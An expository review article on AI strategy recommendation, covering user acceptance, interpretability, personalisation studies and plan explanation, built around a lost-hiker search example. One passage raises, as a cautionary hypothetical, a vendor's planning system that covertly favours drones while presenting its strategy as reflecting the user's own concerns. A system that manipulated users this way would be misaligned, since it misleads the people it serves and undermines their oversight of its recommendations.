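# Strategy recommendation in mixed-initiative human–AI collaboration, and why recommended strategies must be interpretable and acceptable

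## What strategy recommendation is

Strategy recommendation is a form of human–AI collaboration in which an AI system proposes an approach to a shared task and a person decides whether to adopt it. The task might be searching for a missing person, scheduling factory work or playing a board game. A strategy here is a statement of the goals and constraints for the whole task. In a search, for example, the strategy might be to cover the valley before the ridge and keep everyone off the cliffs after dark.

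The term "strategy recommendation" comes from Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the design of user-centric strategy recommendation systems for collaborative Human–AI tasks*. They define it as "recommending appropriate strategies to a user in a mixed-initiative task". The AI system would ask about the user's preferences, then propose "an executable strategy that the human can accept, reject, or modify". They want such systems to spare people from writing strategies themselves, because people often know what they want from a robot or a planning program but lack the technical training to write it as instructions the machine can run.

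A strategy is executable if it is precise enough for a planner (a program that works out which actions will reach a goal) or a learning system to act on without further instruction. For example, "nobody on the ridge after dark" is executable, but "be careful on the ridge" is too vague. A user can accept a recommended strategy and let it go ahead, modify part of it, or reject it. Dodeja and colleagues do not specify what happens after a rejection. The system might propose something else, or the user might carry on alone.

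### Mixed initiative

In the 1990s, researchers used "mixed-initiative" for interactions in which either party, human or machine, could take the lead, but they disagreed about what taking the lead meant. Jiang and Arkin (2015) list three definitions that Cohen and colleagues had set out for conversational and problem-solving programs: controlling the flow of a conversation, exercising the power to perform a task, and seizing control of a conversation by presenting a goal. Each party may hold the initiative under a different definition, as when one asks all the questions and the other decides how the work gets done.

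*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the idea to office software. Interface researchers were then divided between those who wanted agents that act on the user's behalf and those who wanted better tools for users to operate themselves. Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches and set out twelve principles for doing so. For example, a program that is unsure of the user's goals should ask, if the answer is worth the interruption. Users should be able to decline an offer easily, and designers should expect that users will often want to finish or refine what the program has begun.

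His test program, LookOut, read an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in. The user could save, dismiss or edit the draft, which already amounts to accepting, rejecting or modifying a recommendation. The draft was small enough (a date, a time, a subject line) for the user to check at a glance.

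Horvitz used expected utility to determine when a program should act on its guess about a user's goal. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, B the benefit of acting if the user has it, and L the loss from acting if the user does not, with B and L both measured against doing nothing. Acting has the higher expected value when pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p is above the threshold p* = L / (L + B). An unwanted calendar window takes one click to close, so L is small and the program can reasonably act on a guess. Sending a dozen searchers to the wrong hillside wastes hours. With L that large, the threshold approaches 1, and there is a strong case for proposing the action first and acting only if the user agrees.

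*Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams* (Jiang and Odom, 2018) treats initiative as an element of a task, which can range from steering the robot to setting the mission's goals. The paper's search-and-rescue robot estimates what its remote operator is doing and decides whether to follow, take over or hand control back. For instance, it might take over a search when the operator has spent too long in one spot. Strategy recommendation is at the goal-setting end of this range, where the AI system takes the initiative by proposing a strategy and then waits for a response.

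Waiting leaves the user with control over how to proceed and responsibility for the decision, which *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) calls agency. The AI system is closer to an adviser. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) uses a definition of advising as professional support from someone who has no authority over the person advised. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system may carry out the strategy it recommended, and most advisers do not. Researchers also disagree about whether the person should always have final authority. Jiang and Odom cite a principle of human-centred automation that gives the operator this authority, but they also cite a counterargument by Moray and colleagues that automation must have it when time is critical. Dodeja and colleagues favour the operator, at least when a strategy is being chosen.

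### What the user is choosing

A suggestion to send the dog team to the stream concerns a single action. The person in charge can judge it immediately, but it gives no further guidance once the dogs have gone. A full plan specifies every party, place and hour, which leaves little to interpretation, but it goes out of date as soon as a drone breaks down. A strategy still applies after the breakdown, because the planner can work out a new allocation from the same aims. This flexibility means that the user approves behaviour in situations that neither she nor the system has listed.

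Dodeja and colleagues also distinguish their task from that of recommender systems in online shops and social networks. A shop recommends existing items and can draw on the customer's past purchases and the ratings of similar customers. A recommended strategy may be new, so nobody has rated it. It also governs what the AI system itself will do. In a search for a lost person, a bad strategy largely harms that person rather than the user who receives the recommendation.

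Dodeja and colleagues express strategies as goals and constraints. Goals are states the user would like to reach, and constraints are conditions on how to reach them. In their version, each strategy consists of ratings of the same six goals as unfavourable, neutral or favourable, plus constraints written as separate statements, such as "I must protect the borders of Asgard" (Asgard is a region on the map of their test game). They present the format as a middle ground between ordinary language and the black-box optimisation that produces AI systems' behaviour. Planning and learning methods can both take goals and constraints as a task specification.

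The claim that people can read the format has less support. In a preprint of the same title, Dodeja, Tambwekar and colleagues (2023) justified goals and constraints only as an effective way to program an agent. They added the claim about human understanding in the journal version, citing a general theory of abstraction but not testing the claim themselves. They also let participants watch a simulation of each strategy to help anyone who had difficulty with the written goals and constraints, so they evidently expected that some would.

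### A lost hiker, as a written strategy

Suppose, in an invented example, that a hiker has not come back from a day's walk. Two areas are worth searching, a wooded valley and the rocky ridge above it. The search coordinator has a dozen people on foot, two drones and a planning system that can allocate them. The system asks whether she would rather cover one area thoroughly or both thinly, and how much strength she wants to keep for a second day. Then it proposes this:

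- Goal: search the valley thoroughly (weight 6)
- Goal: search the ridge thoroughly (weight 2)
- Goal: keep the searchers rested for a second day (weight 2)
- Constraint: nobody on foot on the ridge after dark
- Constraint: a radio for every party

The system adds a reason for the weights, which is that the hiker's phone last connected to a mast that serves the valley.

A simple planner could use the list to score candidate plans. It discards any plan that breaks a constraint, gives each remaining plan x a mark gᵢ(x) from 0 to 1 on each goal i, and multiplies each mark by the goal's weight wᵢ. It then chooses the plan with the largest total, the sum of wᵢgᵢ(x). Here are three candidates with made-up marks.

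| Plan | Valley | Ridge | Rest | Score | Meets the constraints? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the valley | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Split, off the ridge by dusk | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Split, on the ridge all night | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 7.0 | No |

The night plan has the best score, but the planner discards it because it violates a constraint, and covering more ground can't make up for that. The best remaining plan is the all-valley plan.

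If the coordinator accepts, nobody will search the ridge today. She needs to know this, but it is hard to see from the list. A weight of 2 suggests some searching on the ridge, but with these marks it produces none. She also needs to know the reason, because the weights are only as reliable as the phone record. If the battery died at noon, the record is a poor guide to where the hiker was by evening.

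Suppose another walker tells the coordinator that he saw the hiker near the top of the ridge at four o'clock, and the system does not have this report. If she knows that the valley's weight depends on the phone, she can see that the sighting undercuts that weight, and she has good grounds to reject the strategy. She could not tell from the weights alone whether the system had already accounted for the sighting.

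Or she could modify the strategy by moving some weight, d, from the valley to the ridge. The all-valley plan then scores 6.4 − 0.9d and the daylight split scores 6.0 + 0.1d, so they tie at d = 0.4. A shift of 0.3 leaves the plan unchanged, while a shift of 0.5 sends people up the ridge. A coordinator who does not know this threshold may make a small change, get the same plan back, and conclude that the sighting made no difference. Deleting the rule about darkness looks like a similarly small edit, but it would produce the night plan at once.

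### Why interpretable, and why acceptable

Dodeja and colleagues write that strategies "need to be deemed by a user as interpretable and acceptable". They define neither word and give little argument for these requirements before moving on to personalisation. The argument is fairly easy to reconstruct once both words are defined.

A strategy is interpretable if the user can tell what it will lead to and why the system proposed it, and acceptable if the user is willing to let it go ahead. Both depend on the user as well as the strategy, so a list that is clear to an experienced coordinator may be opaque to a volunteer. A coordinator's word more or less settles whether she is willing, but she can be mistaken about whether she understands, for example if she reads a weight of 2 as a little searching on the ridge. Checking her understanding would require a question with a right answer, such as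 where the searchers will be at three o'clock.

Recommended strategies need to be interpretable because the user's decision is supposed to be a check on the system. It works as a check only if she would respond differently to a bad strategy, and a coordinator who cannot tell what a strategy will lead to has little basis for doing so. Her approval then makes her responsible without making the hiker any safer. To modify a strategy, she must foresee the effects of her change as well as those of the original strategy. Otherwise, she may spoil a good strategy as easily as she improves a poor one.

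A recommended strategy must be acceptable to the user because she makes the final decision. If a coordinator rejects a strategy for finding missing hikers, nobody carries it out, however good it is.

One fair objection to requiring interpretability is that someone can have good grounds for accepting a strategy she does not understand. If the system's proposals turned out well in fifty earlier searches, that record is evidence. But it is evidence about the system in general, and it would not alert her when a particular proposal depends on a dead phone. The argument for acceptability has a different weakness. It shows that people will use a strategy only if they find it acceptable, but not that acceptable strategies are any good, since a system could win approval by recommending what users already do.

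A strategy can also be interpretable without being acceptable, or the reverse. For example, the system might propose dropping the rule about darkness and explain that this would raise the score from 6.4 to 7.0, since parties could stay on the ridge all night. The coordinator understands exactly what would happen and why, but she refuses because she will not risk a searcher's fall to cover more ground. A longer explanation would not help. The reverse could happen in the fourteenth hour of a search, when a system that has been right all week proposes a strategy with forty weighted goals. The coordinator cannot tell where it would send anyone, but she approves it because she is tired and the system's earlier strategies worked.

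The 2024 paper has no data on how often either happens. Dodeja and colleagues asked people to assess strategies for the board game Risk and measured usability, workload, the perceived intelligence of the system, how well the recommendations matched the participant's own strategy, and which style of recommendation people preferred. They did not measure interpretability, but relied on participants to confirm that they had understood each strategy. They also did not observe acceptance directly, because participants rated strategies without having to play them.

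The two requirements leave open much of what makes a strategy good to recommend, and there are four main views. The first is that a strategy should fit the user's preferences, because people more readily accept a proposal that resembles what they would have chosen. The second is that understanding matters most, so the system should explain a strategy until the user can see what it will lead to and why. The third is that a strategy should be judged by what the person and the AI system achieve together with it, whether or not the user likes it. The fourth is that people should help make the strategy in the first place.

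## The view that a strategy should fit its user's preferences

On the first view, the best strategy to recommend is the one the user would have written herself, given enough time and technical skill. The system has to find out how she wants the task done and turn that into goals and constraints. Two coordinators searching the same valley and ridge might want different things. One might prefer to finish an area before starting another, while the other might want a few people everywhere by nightfall. Neither is mistaken, and the same strategy would suit at most one of them.

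### The case for fit

Part of the case is practical. In the format that Dodeja and colleagues used for Risk, each of the six goals takes one of three ratings, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of ratings even without constraints. Few players could pick out the set that describes how they play, but most could say what they would do next on a particular board, and a system can infer the ratings from such answers.

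Evidence also suggests that people resist advice that ignores their circumstances. Dodeja and colleagues cite work on medical AI by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), who found that people are reluctant to use generic systems because they doubt that these can account for what is unique about them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, gives the idea broader support. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and had coders rate each task on how capable AI seemed at it and how much it called for personalisation. People preferred AI to a human for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales, where AI seemed more capable and personalisation was unnecessary. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, stresses in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer the human if either condition fails.

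People plausibly want a search strategy tailored to them, which would put a generic system at a disadvantage. But these studies compared AI with humans and don't show that personalising an AI system overcomes the aversion. The disadvantage may also be small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.21). They argue that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

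A strategy that matches how someone already tends to act may also be easier to carry out. A coordinator who always searches one area at a time knows how to brief her teams for that approach and will notice early if it is going badly. Dodeja and colleagues suggest that people may play a game better with a strategy that suits their style, but they did not test this.

### From three answers to a strategy

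Players of Risk place troops on a map and attack neighbouring territories. In the researchers' version, three players compete until one holds the whole map. The recommendation system had to infer a player's preferences from three questions, each with two possible answers.

Dodeja and colleagues include the questions in their 2023 preprint. In the first, the player sees a board in mid-attack and chooses between fighting through the continent of Asgard one territory at a time and occupying empty territories on another continent. In another, the player chooses between going after opponents individually and attacking whichever is easier to defeat. In a third, the player decides which of two continents is more valuable to hold.

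The questions form a tree in which each answer determines the next question, so each player sees only three of the seven questions. The three two-way answers lead to one of eight strategies, which people who knew the game had written by hand and which range from highly aggressive to highly defensive. This narrows the options quickly because each answer rules out half of the remaining strategies. However, a player who misreads the first board ends up in the wrong half of the tree, and later answers cannot correct the mistake.

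Suppose a player's answers lead to the fourth strategy, S4. S3 is its nearest neighbour, because a player who reaches S3 gave the same first two answers. S2 shares only the first answer, and S8 is on the far side of the tree. Dodeja and colleagues compared four ways of making a recommendation to this player:

- Single: S4
- Similar: S4, S3 and S2
- Diverse: S4, S2 and S8
- All: S1 to S8

The similar and diverse lists share two of their three strategies, so any difference between them comes from swapping S3 for S8.

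### Do people recognise their own strategy?

Before comparing the four formats, the researchers had to check that the questionnaire led people to a strategy they recognised as theirs. Participants rated four statements, such as "The suggestions made to me were aligned with my strategy", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers call the result alignment, but it measures perceived fit, or how well a strategy seemed to match the participant's own.

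The first twelve people saw only the strategy that matched their answers and rated it 5.44 on average. The researchers worried about confirmation bias, since people who have just answered questions about their preferences may see those preferences in whatever they are shown next. So they added a "reverse" strategy, which differed from the matched one on at least five of the six goals.

| Round | People | What they saw | Matched | Reverse |
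|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot 1 | 12 | Matched strategy only | 5.44 | – |
| Pilot 2 | 3 | One strategy, then the other | 6.33 | 5.42 |
| Pilot 3 | 5 | Both side by side | 4.45 | 5.50 |
| Phase 1 | 15 | Both side by side, after explaining their answers | 5.18 | 3.93 |

In the second pilot, people gave the reverse strategy almost exactly the same score as the first twelve people had given the matched one. In the third, people preferred the reverse strategy on average, and those who preferred it could not coherently explain why. These pilots had only three and five people, so the averages could easily have come out differently. Still, they show that a score of about 5.4 is poor evidence of fit on its own, because people may give the same score to a strategy with nearly every goal changed.

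For the final round, Dodeja and colleagues recruited people with some experience of strategy games and asked them to explain each answer before they saw any strategy. Interviews had suggested that some people's answers did not reflect how they usually played. One participant kept choosing defensive options but described a more aggressive general approach.

After these changes, fifteen people gave the matched strategy an average rating of 5.18 and the reverse one 3.93, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.05). The questionnaire therefore seems to capture something about how people play. But 3.93 is very close to the midpoint of the scale, so people were roughly neutral about the reverse strategy. The researchers also excluded a sixteenth participant, who said the matched strategy represented his choices better but rated the reverse one higher. One person can noticeably change the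 averages in a group this small.

Besides catching mistakes, asking people to explain their answers may influence how they rate strategies afterwards. Someone who has just defended three aggressive moves aloud has a reason to recognise an aggressive strategy as her own, even if she would not have described her play that way an hour earlier. The ratings may therefore partly measure consistency with the questionnaire rather than a settled way of playing. A harder test would be to ask people to describe their usual approach a week beforehand, then see whether they can pick out the matching strategy from several unlabelled ones.

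### One strategy or several

In Phase 2, sixty new participants each received recommendations in one of the four formats. They answered the three questions, explained their answers, and then read their strategies, each with a picture of where a player following it would first place troops. They could also watch two turns of a simulation of each strategy. The researchers kept the simulations short so that participants would not judge a strategy by whether it won, since people might be reluctant to admit that they would have played a losing strategy. The researchers also discarded data from a participant who had rated only how well the simulated strategy was performing.

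Participants rated a single strategy as significantly more usable than three similar ones (p < 0.01). The single strategy also scored higher than the diverse list and the full set of eight, but those differences were not significant. Format had no significant effect on workload or on how intelligent the system seemed. If participants were split evenly, each format had only fifteen people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results therefore don't show that the diverse list was as usable as the single strategy.

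Format made no significant difference to perceived fit either. This is a little surprising, because the diverse list included a strategy from the far side of the tree. Perhaps people rated the list by its best match, since the statements referred to "the suggestions" as a group. Or perhaps the ratings were as undiscriminating as in the early pilots, since people in the single format, like the first twelve pilot participants, had nothing to compare their strategy with.

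Dodeja and colleagues suggest that choice overload, the tendency to become less satisfied or put off deciding when there are too many good options, could explain why people found one strategy more usable than three similar ones. But three is not many, and if the number of options were the whole explanation, the list of eight should have been clearly the least usable, which it was not.

Similarity may explain the result better. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) summarizes research on overload. Consumer psychologists in the 1970s proposed that decisions get better and then worse as the total amount of information grows. Later researchers separated the number of options from the amount of information about each. More information about each option can help, because it gives people something to judge by. More options tend to hurt when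 each has its own advantages and none is clearly best. People then often postpone the decision.

The hiker example shows how this could happen with strategies. Suppose the system offers the coordinator three similar strategies, with valley and ridge weights of 6 and 2, 5.8 and 2.2, and 5.5 and 2.5. The first two produce the same plan, with everyone in the valley. The third sends people up the ridge, because it shifts 0.5 of weight from the valley to the ridge and a shift of 0.4 is enough to change the plan. She has to read three nearly identical lists and can't tell from them that only the third leads to a different plan. A strategy that put most of the weight on the ridge would give her more to think about but would be much easier to tell apart from the others.

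*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines, sensibly advises designers to prefer diverse options, avoid offering too many, and put the likeliest first. If options look alike, designers should describe each briefly and highlight the differences. Dodeja and colleagues put the closest match first but did not tell participants, who therefore could not use the order to save themselves work.

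Even a handful of options can be too many. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reduced the number of recommendations after pilot participants reported feeling overwhelmed by six. Those participants initially saw only a title and an explanation for each item, which is far less to take in than six goals and a set of constraints. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) instead argues for keeping the options but presenting them in sequence. A strategy recommender could do this by starting with the closest match and then offering a contrasting one. This idea fits a result from the Risk study, in which participants who felt that their recommendations matched their preferences were also more favourable towards receiving diverse strategies (p < 0.05).

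The number of options people prefer is not necessarily the number that helps them choose well. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they tried to contain a wildfire on a ten-by-ten grid. On each turn, an AI agent scored every burning tile on how useful it would be to put it out, and the player could choose only from tiles whose scores were within a margin, ε, of the best. Apart from a little random variation, a margin of 0 left one tile and a margin of 1 left all of them.

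Players did best with a margin of about 0.1, scoring about 30% better than people who chose freely and about 2% better than the AI agent playing alone. So a short list of good options beat both a free choice and a single answer. The players were choosing single actions and had to choose from the list. A coordinator choosing a strategy for a whole search can reject every option, so the best length for her list could be quite different.

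### Personality and age

Dodeja and colleagues also wanted to know whether the best format depends on the person. Before the task, participants completed a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness, neuroticism and extraversion). At the end, they rated sixteen statements, four for each format, about how they would like to receive strategies.

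The paper is inconsistent about conscientiousness. According to the abstract, this trait notably affects which type of system people prefer, and according to the discussion, it significantly reduced the preference for a single strategy. But in the table of statistical models, the model for that preference includes both conscientiousness and age, and only age is listed as significant. The researchers did find that more conscientious people rated the system as more usable in general (p < 0.01).

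The difference matters because the researchers base a practical suggestion on the unsupported claim. They note that conscientiousness is important in surgeons and helicopter pilots, and suggest that people in such jobs may not want a single recommendation. Without evidence for the claim, this suggestion is not a sound basis for designing a system for pilots.

Older participants preferred a single strategy (p < 0.01). The researchers speculate that older people are confident in their own strategies and don't want to spend time on alternatives. However, the participants were 18 to 31 years old, with an average age of 23.5, so "older" here means the late twenties. The result is little evidence of what a fifty-year-old coordinator with decades of search experience would prefer.

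More agreeable participants reported a higher workload (p < 0.05), perhaps because they dutifully watched every simulation. This could easily be a chance finding, because it only just passed the usual threshold and the researchers chose their predictors using the same sixty people they tested them on, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. For each outcome, they started with a model containing all the traits, other predictors and pairwise interactions, then removed predictors until they reached the best score on a measure that penalises complexity.

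Earlier research on recommender systems found that introverts prefer diverse lists and that less open people prefer recommendations close to what they already know. Neither pattern appears in the Risk results. That might be because strategies differ from ordinary recommendations, or because sixty people are too few to show either pattern.

The preference questionnaire also has problems. Its scoring partly guarantees the finding, which the researchers call intuitive, that people who liked similar strategies tended to dislike diverse ones (p < 0.01). Agreeing that a set of similar plans is better to pick from than a set of dissimilar ones raises the score for "similar". Agreeing with a nearly identical statement, that all the plans should be similar rather than dissimilar, lowers the score for "diverse". Someone who gives the same opinion twice therefore moves the two scores in opposite directions.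 The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet done the factor analysis that would show whether the statements measure four separate preferences.

Participants also had to imagine an AI agent that understood their preferences and made accurate recommendations, which gave them less reason to look at alternatives. The questionnaire does not cover a coordinator who suspects that the system has misunderstood her and so has a much better reason to ask for a second strategy.

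### Seeming to fit

Participants who felt that their recommendations fitted them also rated the system as more usable and more intelligent (both p < 0.01). Dodeja and colleagues describe perceived fit as increasing usability, but the study can't establish that, because everyone received a strategy matched to their answers and the researchers looked at how the ratings varied together. A participant who enjoyed the session might have given high marks for everything. A better test would randomly assign people to a matched or a reverse strategy without telling them which.

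If perceived fit does make a system seem more intelligent, the effect is worrying as well as useful, because a weak player who receives a strategy built from her own bad habits may think the system is clever. The researchers call their finding a "cautionary tale" and refer to dark patterns, designs that trick people into doing something that does not benefit them. To guard against this, they want some minimum confidence that a strategy is correct before a system recommends it.

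Judging by the pilot studies, the trick might take little effort. A company could ask users a few questions about their preferences, then give them all the same strategy, and many might think it fitted them. The researchers' safeguard would stop the company from recommending a terrible strategy this way, but not a passable one that served its own interests. For example, a drone manufacturer could supply a planning system that always favours drones over people on foot and presents this to the coordinator as a reflection of her concern for her searchers' safety.

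A user would be harder to fool if she could see how each of her answers affected the strategy. One participant in the Risk study asked Dodeja and colleagues for a fuller explanation of this kind, to feel more confident in the strategy.

### Whether people accept what fits them

The Risk participants rated their strategies without having to play, change or reject one. Dodeja and colleagues hope to run a later experiment in which people direct a robot using strategies it recommends. As of October 2026, neither that experiment nor a replication of the original appears to have been published.

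*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing acceptance. In a simulation, 54 students played a soldier who searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. Before each site, a drone estimates the chance of a threat, and a recommender advises whether to send in an armoured robot for protection. Waiting for the robot takes about 15 seconds. Going in without it is faster, but the soldier loses health if there is a gunman inside. The player can follow the advice or ignore it.

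The right advice depends on how much the player cares about health compared with time. Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on time. Let p be the chance of a threat, H the harm from meeting a gunman unprotected and T the time lost waiting for the robot. If the recommender considers only the current site, it should advise using the robot when wpH > (1 − w)T. Suppose H is twice T. A player with w = 0.5 should then use the robot only when the chance of a threat is above 50%, while a player with w = 0.8 should use it when the chance is above 12.5%. At a site with a 30% chance of a threat, the recommender should therefore advise the second player to use the robot and the first to go without it.

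Each student completed three missions, one with each version of the recommender. The first version used fixed weights and assumed that the player shared them. The second learned the player's weights and used them to predict the player's trust and behaviour, but still optimised for its own weights. The third learned the player's weights and optimised for them. In Experiment 1, with 30 students, learning started from a good estimate based on earlier participants. In Experiment 2, with 24 students, it started with no information about what people wanted.

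| | Fixed weights | Learned, not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Exp. 1: average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Exp. 1: team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Exp. 2: advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Exp. 2: average trust, 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Exp. 2: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

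Experiment 2 is good evidence that fit affects acceptance. When the recommender adopted the players' weights, they followed its advice at about seven more sites out of 40, trusted it more and felt less frustrated. In Experiment 1, adopting each student's weights made no difference to trust or acceptance. Bhat and colleagues think this is because the starting estimate was already close to what the students wanted, which left little to personalise. The students also said they were less willing to rely on the adaptive recommender than on the one with fixed weights, possibly because the adaptive one was less predictable.

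None of the differences in team performance was significant. Bhat and colleagues measured performance by combining the soldier's remaining health and time according to the weights each player had stated beforehand, so even by the players' own standards, fitting the advice to them produced no measurable benefit. With so few students, a real benefit could have gone unnoticed. Still, the extra acceptance in Experiment 2 cannot be counted as appropriate reliance, which would mean following advice that was better than the player's own choice and rejecting advice that was worse.

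The way the recommender learns also shows why it is risky to treat acceptance as a sign of fit. It updates its estimate of a player's weights each time she follows or ignores its advice, but she may follow the advice only because she trusts the recommender. In the model, a player with trust t follows the advice automatically with probability t and otherwise decides for herself. If she would choose the recommended action with probability q when deciding for herself, she follows the advice with overall probability t + (1 − t)q.

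For example, a player with trust of 0.9 follows advice that suits her (q = 0.8) 98% of the time and advice that does not (q = 0.2) 92% of the time. Her acceptance is therefore very weak evidence of what she wants. Her refusals are much stronger evidence, because she refuses unsuitable advice four times as often as suitable advice (8% against 2%). A system that learned mainly from acceptances could drift away from a trusting user's preferences while she continued to approve its advice.

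It also matters whether a preference expresses a value or a belief. How much danger searchers should face to save an hour is a question of values, and a system has good reason to follow the coordinator's answer. But when she puts most of the weight on the valley, she is mainly expressing a belief about where the hiker is. If she is wrong, a strategy that fits her preference will send the searchers to the wrong place, and she will approve of it. On a question like that, the phone record is more useful to her than a strategy that agrees with her. The Risk questionnaire also mixes values and beliefs. Whether to play aggressively is partly a matter of taste, but a player can be wrong about which continent is more valuable.

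## The view that a strategy should be explained until its user understands it

A coordinator may also reject a good strategy because she doesn't know a relevant fact. On the second view, the system should then explain the strategy rather than change it.

Suppose she has last year's map, while the system has drone pictures from this morning that show a collapsed footbridge. It recommends a longer route, which looks to her like a pointless detour. If the system gave her the route she expected, the searchers would arrive at a river they could not cross. If it recommended the detour without a reason, she might well refuse. Telling her about the bridge avoids both outcomes, and she can use the same fact later when she plans how to carry the hiker out.

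As with the phone record, knowing the reason also lets her correct the system, for example if she knows that army engineers put up a temporary bridge an hour ago. A questionnaire about her preferences would probably not have revealed the bridge.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should explain a plan by correcting whatever makes it look wrong to the user, which they call model reconciliation. A model here is a description of the task that a planner can use, containing the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs.

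Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the tucking wastes time. The explanation corrects one thing in that person's model of the robot by adding that moving requires a tucked arm.

Let C(x, M) be the cost of plan x according to model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The system recommends a plan x with the lowest cost in its own model. The plan puzzles the user if C(x, M) is greater than C*(M) in her model, because she can think of a lower-cost plan. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns her model into a new one, M′. Chakraborti and colleagues call it complete if C(x, M′) = C*(M′), meaning she can no longer think of a better plan. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) includes this condition in its definition of an explanation.

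For example, suppose the missing hiker may be sheltering in a hut, and there are four ways to reach it. The times are in minutes on foot.

| Route | Coordinator's map | System's map |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 40 | Blocked |
| Gully | 55 | Blocked |
| Forest road | 70 | 70 |
| Quarry track | 90 | Blocked |

The system recommends the forest road, which the coordinator thinks is 30 minutes slower than the footbridge. To find the shortest complete explanation, the system tries single corrections first. If she learns only that the bridge is down, she will prefer the gully. If she learns only about the landslide in the gully, she will still prefer the bridge. News about the quarry track makes no difference, because she already thinks it is the slowest route. The system then tries pairs. With the bridge and the gully both ruled out, the forest road is the fastest route on her map, so the search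 stops and the explanation leaves out the quarry track.

The system could instead correct only her beliefs about the recommended route. That is easy to compute, but here she has no false beliefs about the forest road, so the explanation would be empty. Listing every difference between the two maps would also work, but after a real disaster the list might be very long.

A short explanation can stop working when the user learns something new. Suppose a colleague correctly tells the coordinator that a cut-through has shortened the quarry track to 60 minutes. She doesn't know that a rockfall has blocked the track further up, so she now thinks the quarry track is better than the forest road. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if it still holds after the user learns any combination of the remaining differences between the models. A monotonic explanation would have mentioned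 the rockfall.

There may also be several shortest explanations. If floodwater had covered the path to the bridge, either the flood or the collapse alone would rule out that route. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, cites evidence that people value such equivalent corrections differently. The coordinator would probably rather hear about the collapse, because the water may go down by morning.

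In computer tests, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated a user's model by deleting parts of a planner's model. In one set of rover problems, one or two corrections were enough even though the models differed in ten places. But finding the corrections can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten.

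The method also assumes that the system has an accurate model of the user's beliefs, and that the user can work out the best plan from those beliefs as well as a planner could. Either assumption could be wrong for a tired coordinator who started using the system that morning.

### Asking "why not?"

*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that relies less on guessing what the user believes. The user asks why the plan leaves out something she expected. The system turns her question into a constraint and plans again, so she can compare the two plans.

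In the lost-hiker example, the planner's best plan sent everyone to the valley and scored 6.4. Suppose the coordinator asks why nobody is going up the ridge. The system then requires that somebody search it, and the best plan becomes the daylight split, which scores 6.0. Coverage of the ridge rises from 0 to 0.7, while coverage of the valley falls from 0.9 to 0.6. She learns that leaving the ridge unsearched gains only 0.4 points.

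This approach is also useful when the disagreement is about what matters. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* points out that model reconciliation would still apply if preferences could count as part of a model. But telling the coordinator that the system gives the ridge a weight of 2 only corrects her beliefs about the system. She may understand how the plan follows from that weight and still think the weight is wrong.

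### Giving users the plan they expect

Explanations take time, and a coordinator handling three radios may not have much. The system could instead choose an explicable plan, meaning one that already makes sense to her, even if that plan is less efficient. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that weighs explaining a plan against choosing an explicable one as it plans.

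Suppose the footbridge and the gully are passable after all, but damage has made them slow. The footbridge takes 100 minutes and the gully 80, but the coordinator still expects them to take 40 and 55. The system has three options.

| Route | What the system has to explain | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Forest road | The bridge and the gully are slow | 70 |
| Gully | The bridge is slow | 80 |
| Footbridge | Nothing | 100 |

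If each correction counts as k minutes, the totals are 70 + 2k for the forest road, 80 + k for the gully and 100 for the footbridge. The forest road is best when k is below 10, the gully when k is between 10 and 20, and the footbridge when k is above 20.

This makes sense for a robot that only has to avoid puzzling people nearby, but it is harder to defend when someone has to approve the plan. The coordinator would readily accept the footbridge plan, but it would not be interpretable to her, because she would expect the searchers to reach the hut in 40 minutes and they would take 100.

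### Testing the explanations on people

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building has current information on where rubble blocks the way, while its commander outside has the old map.

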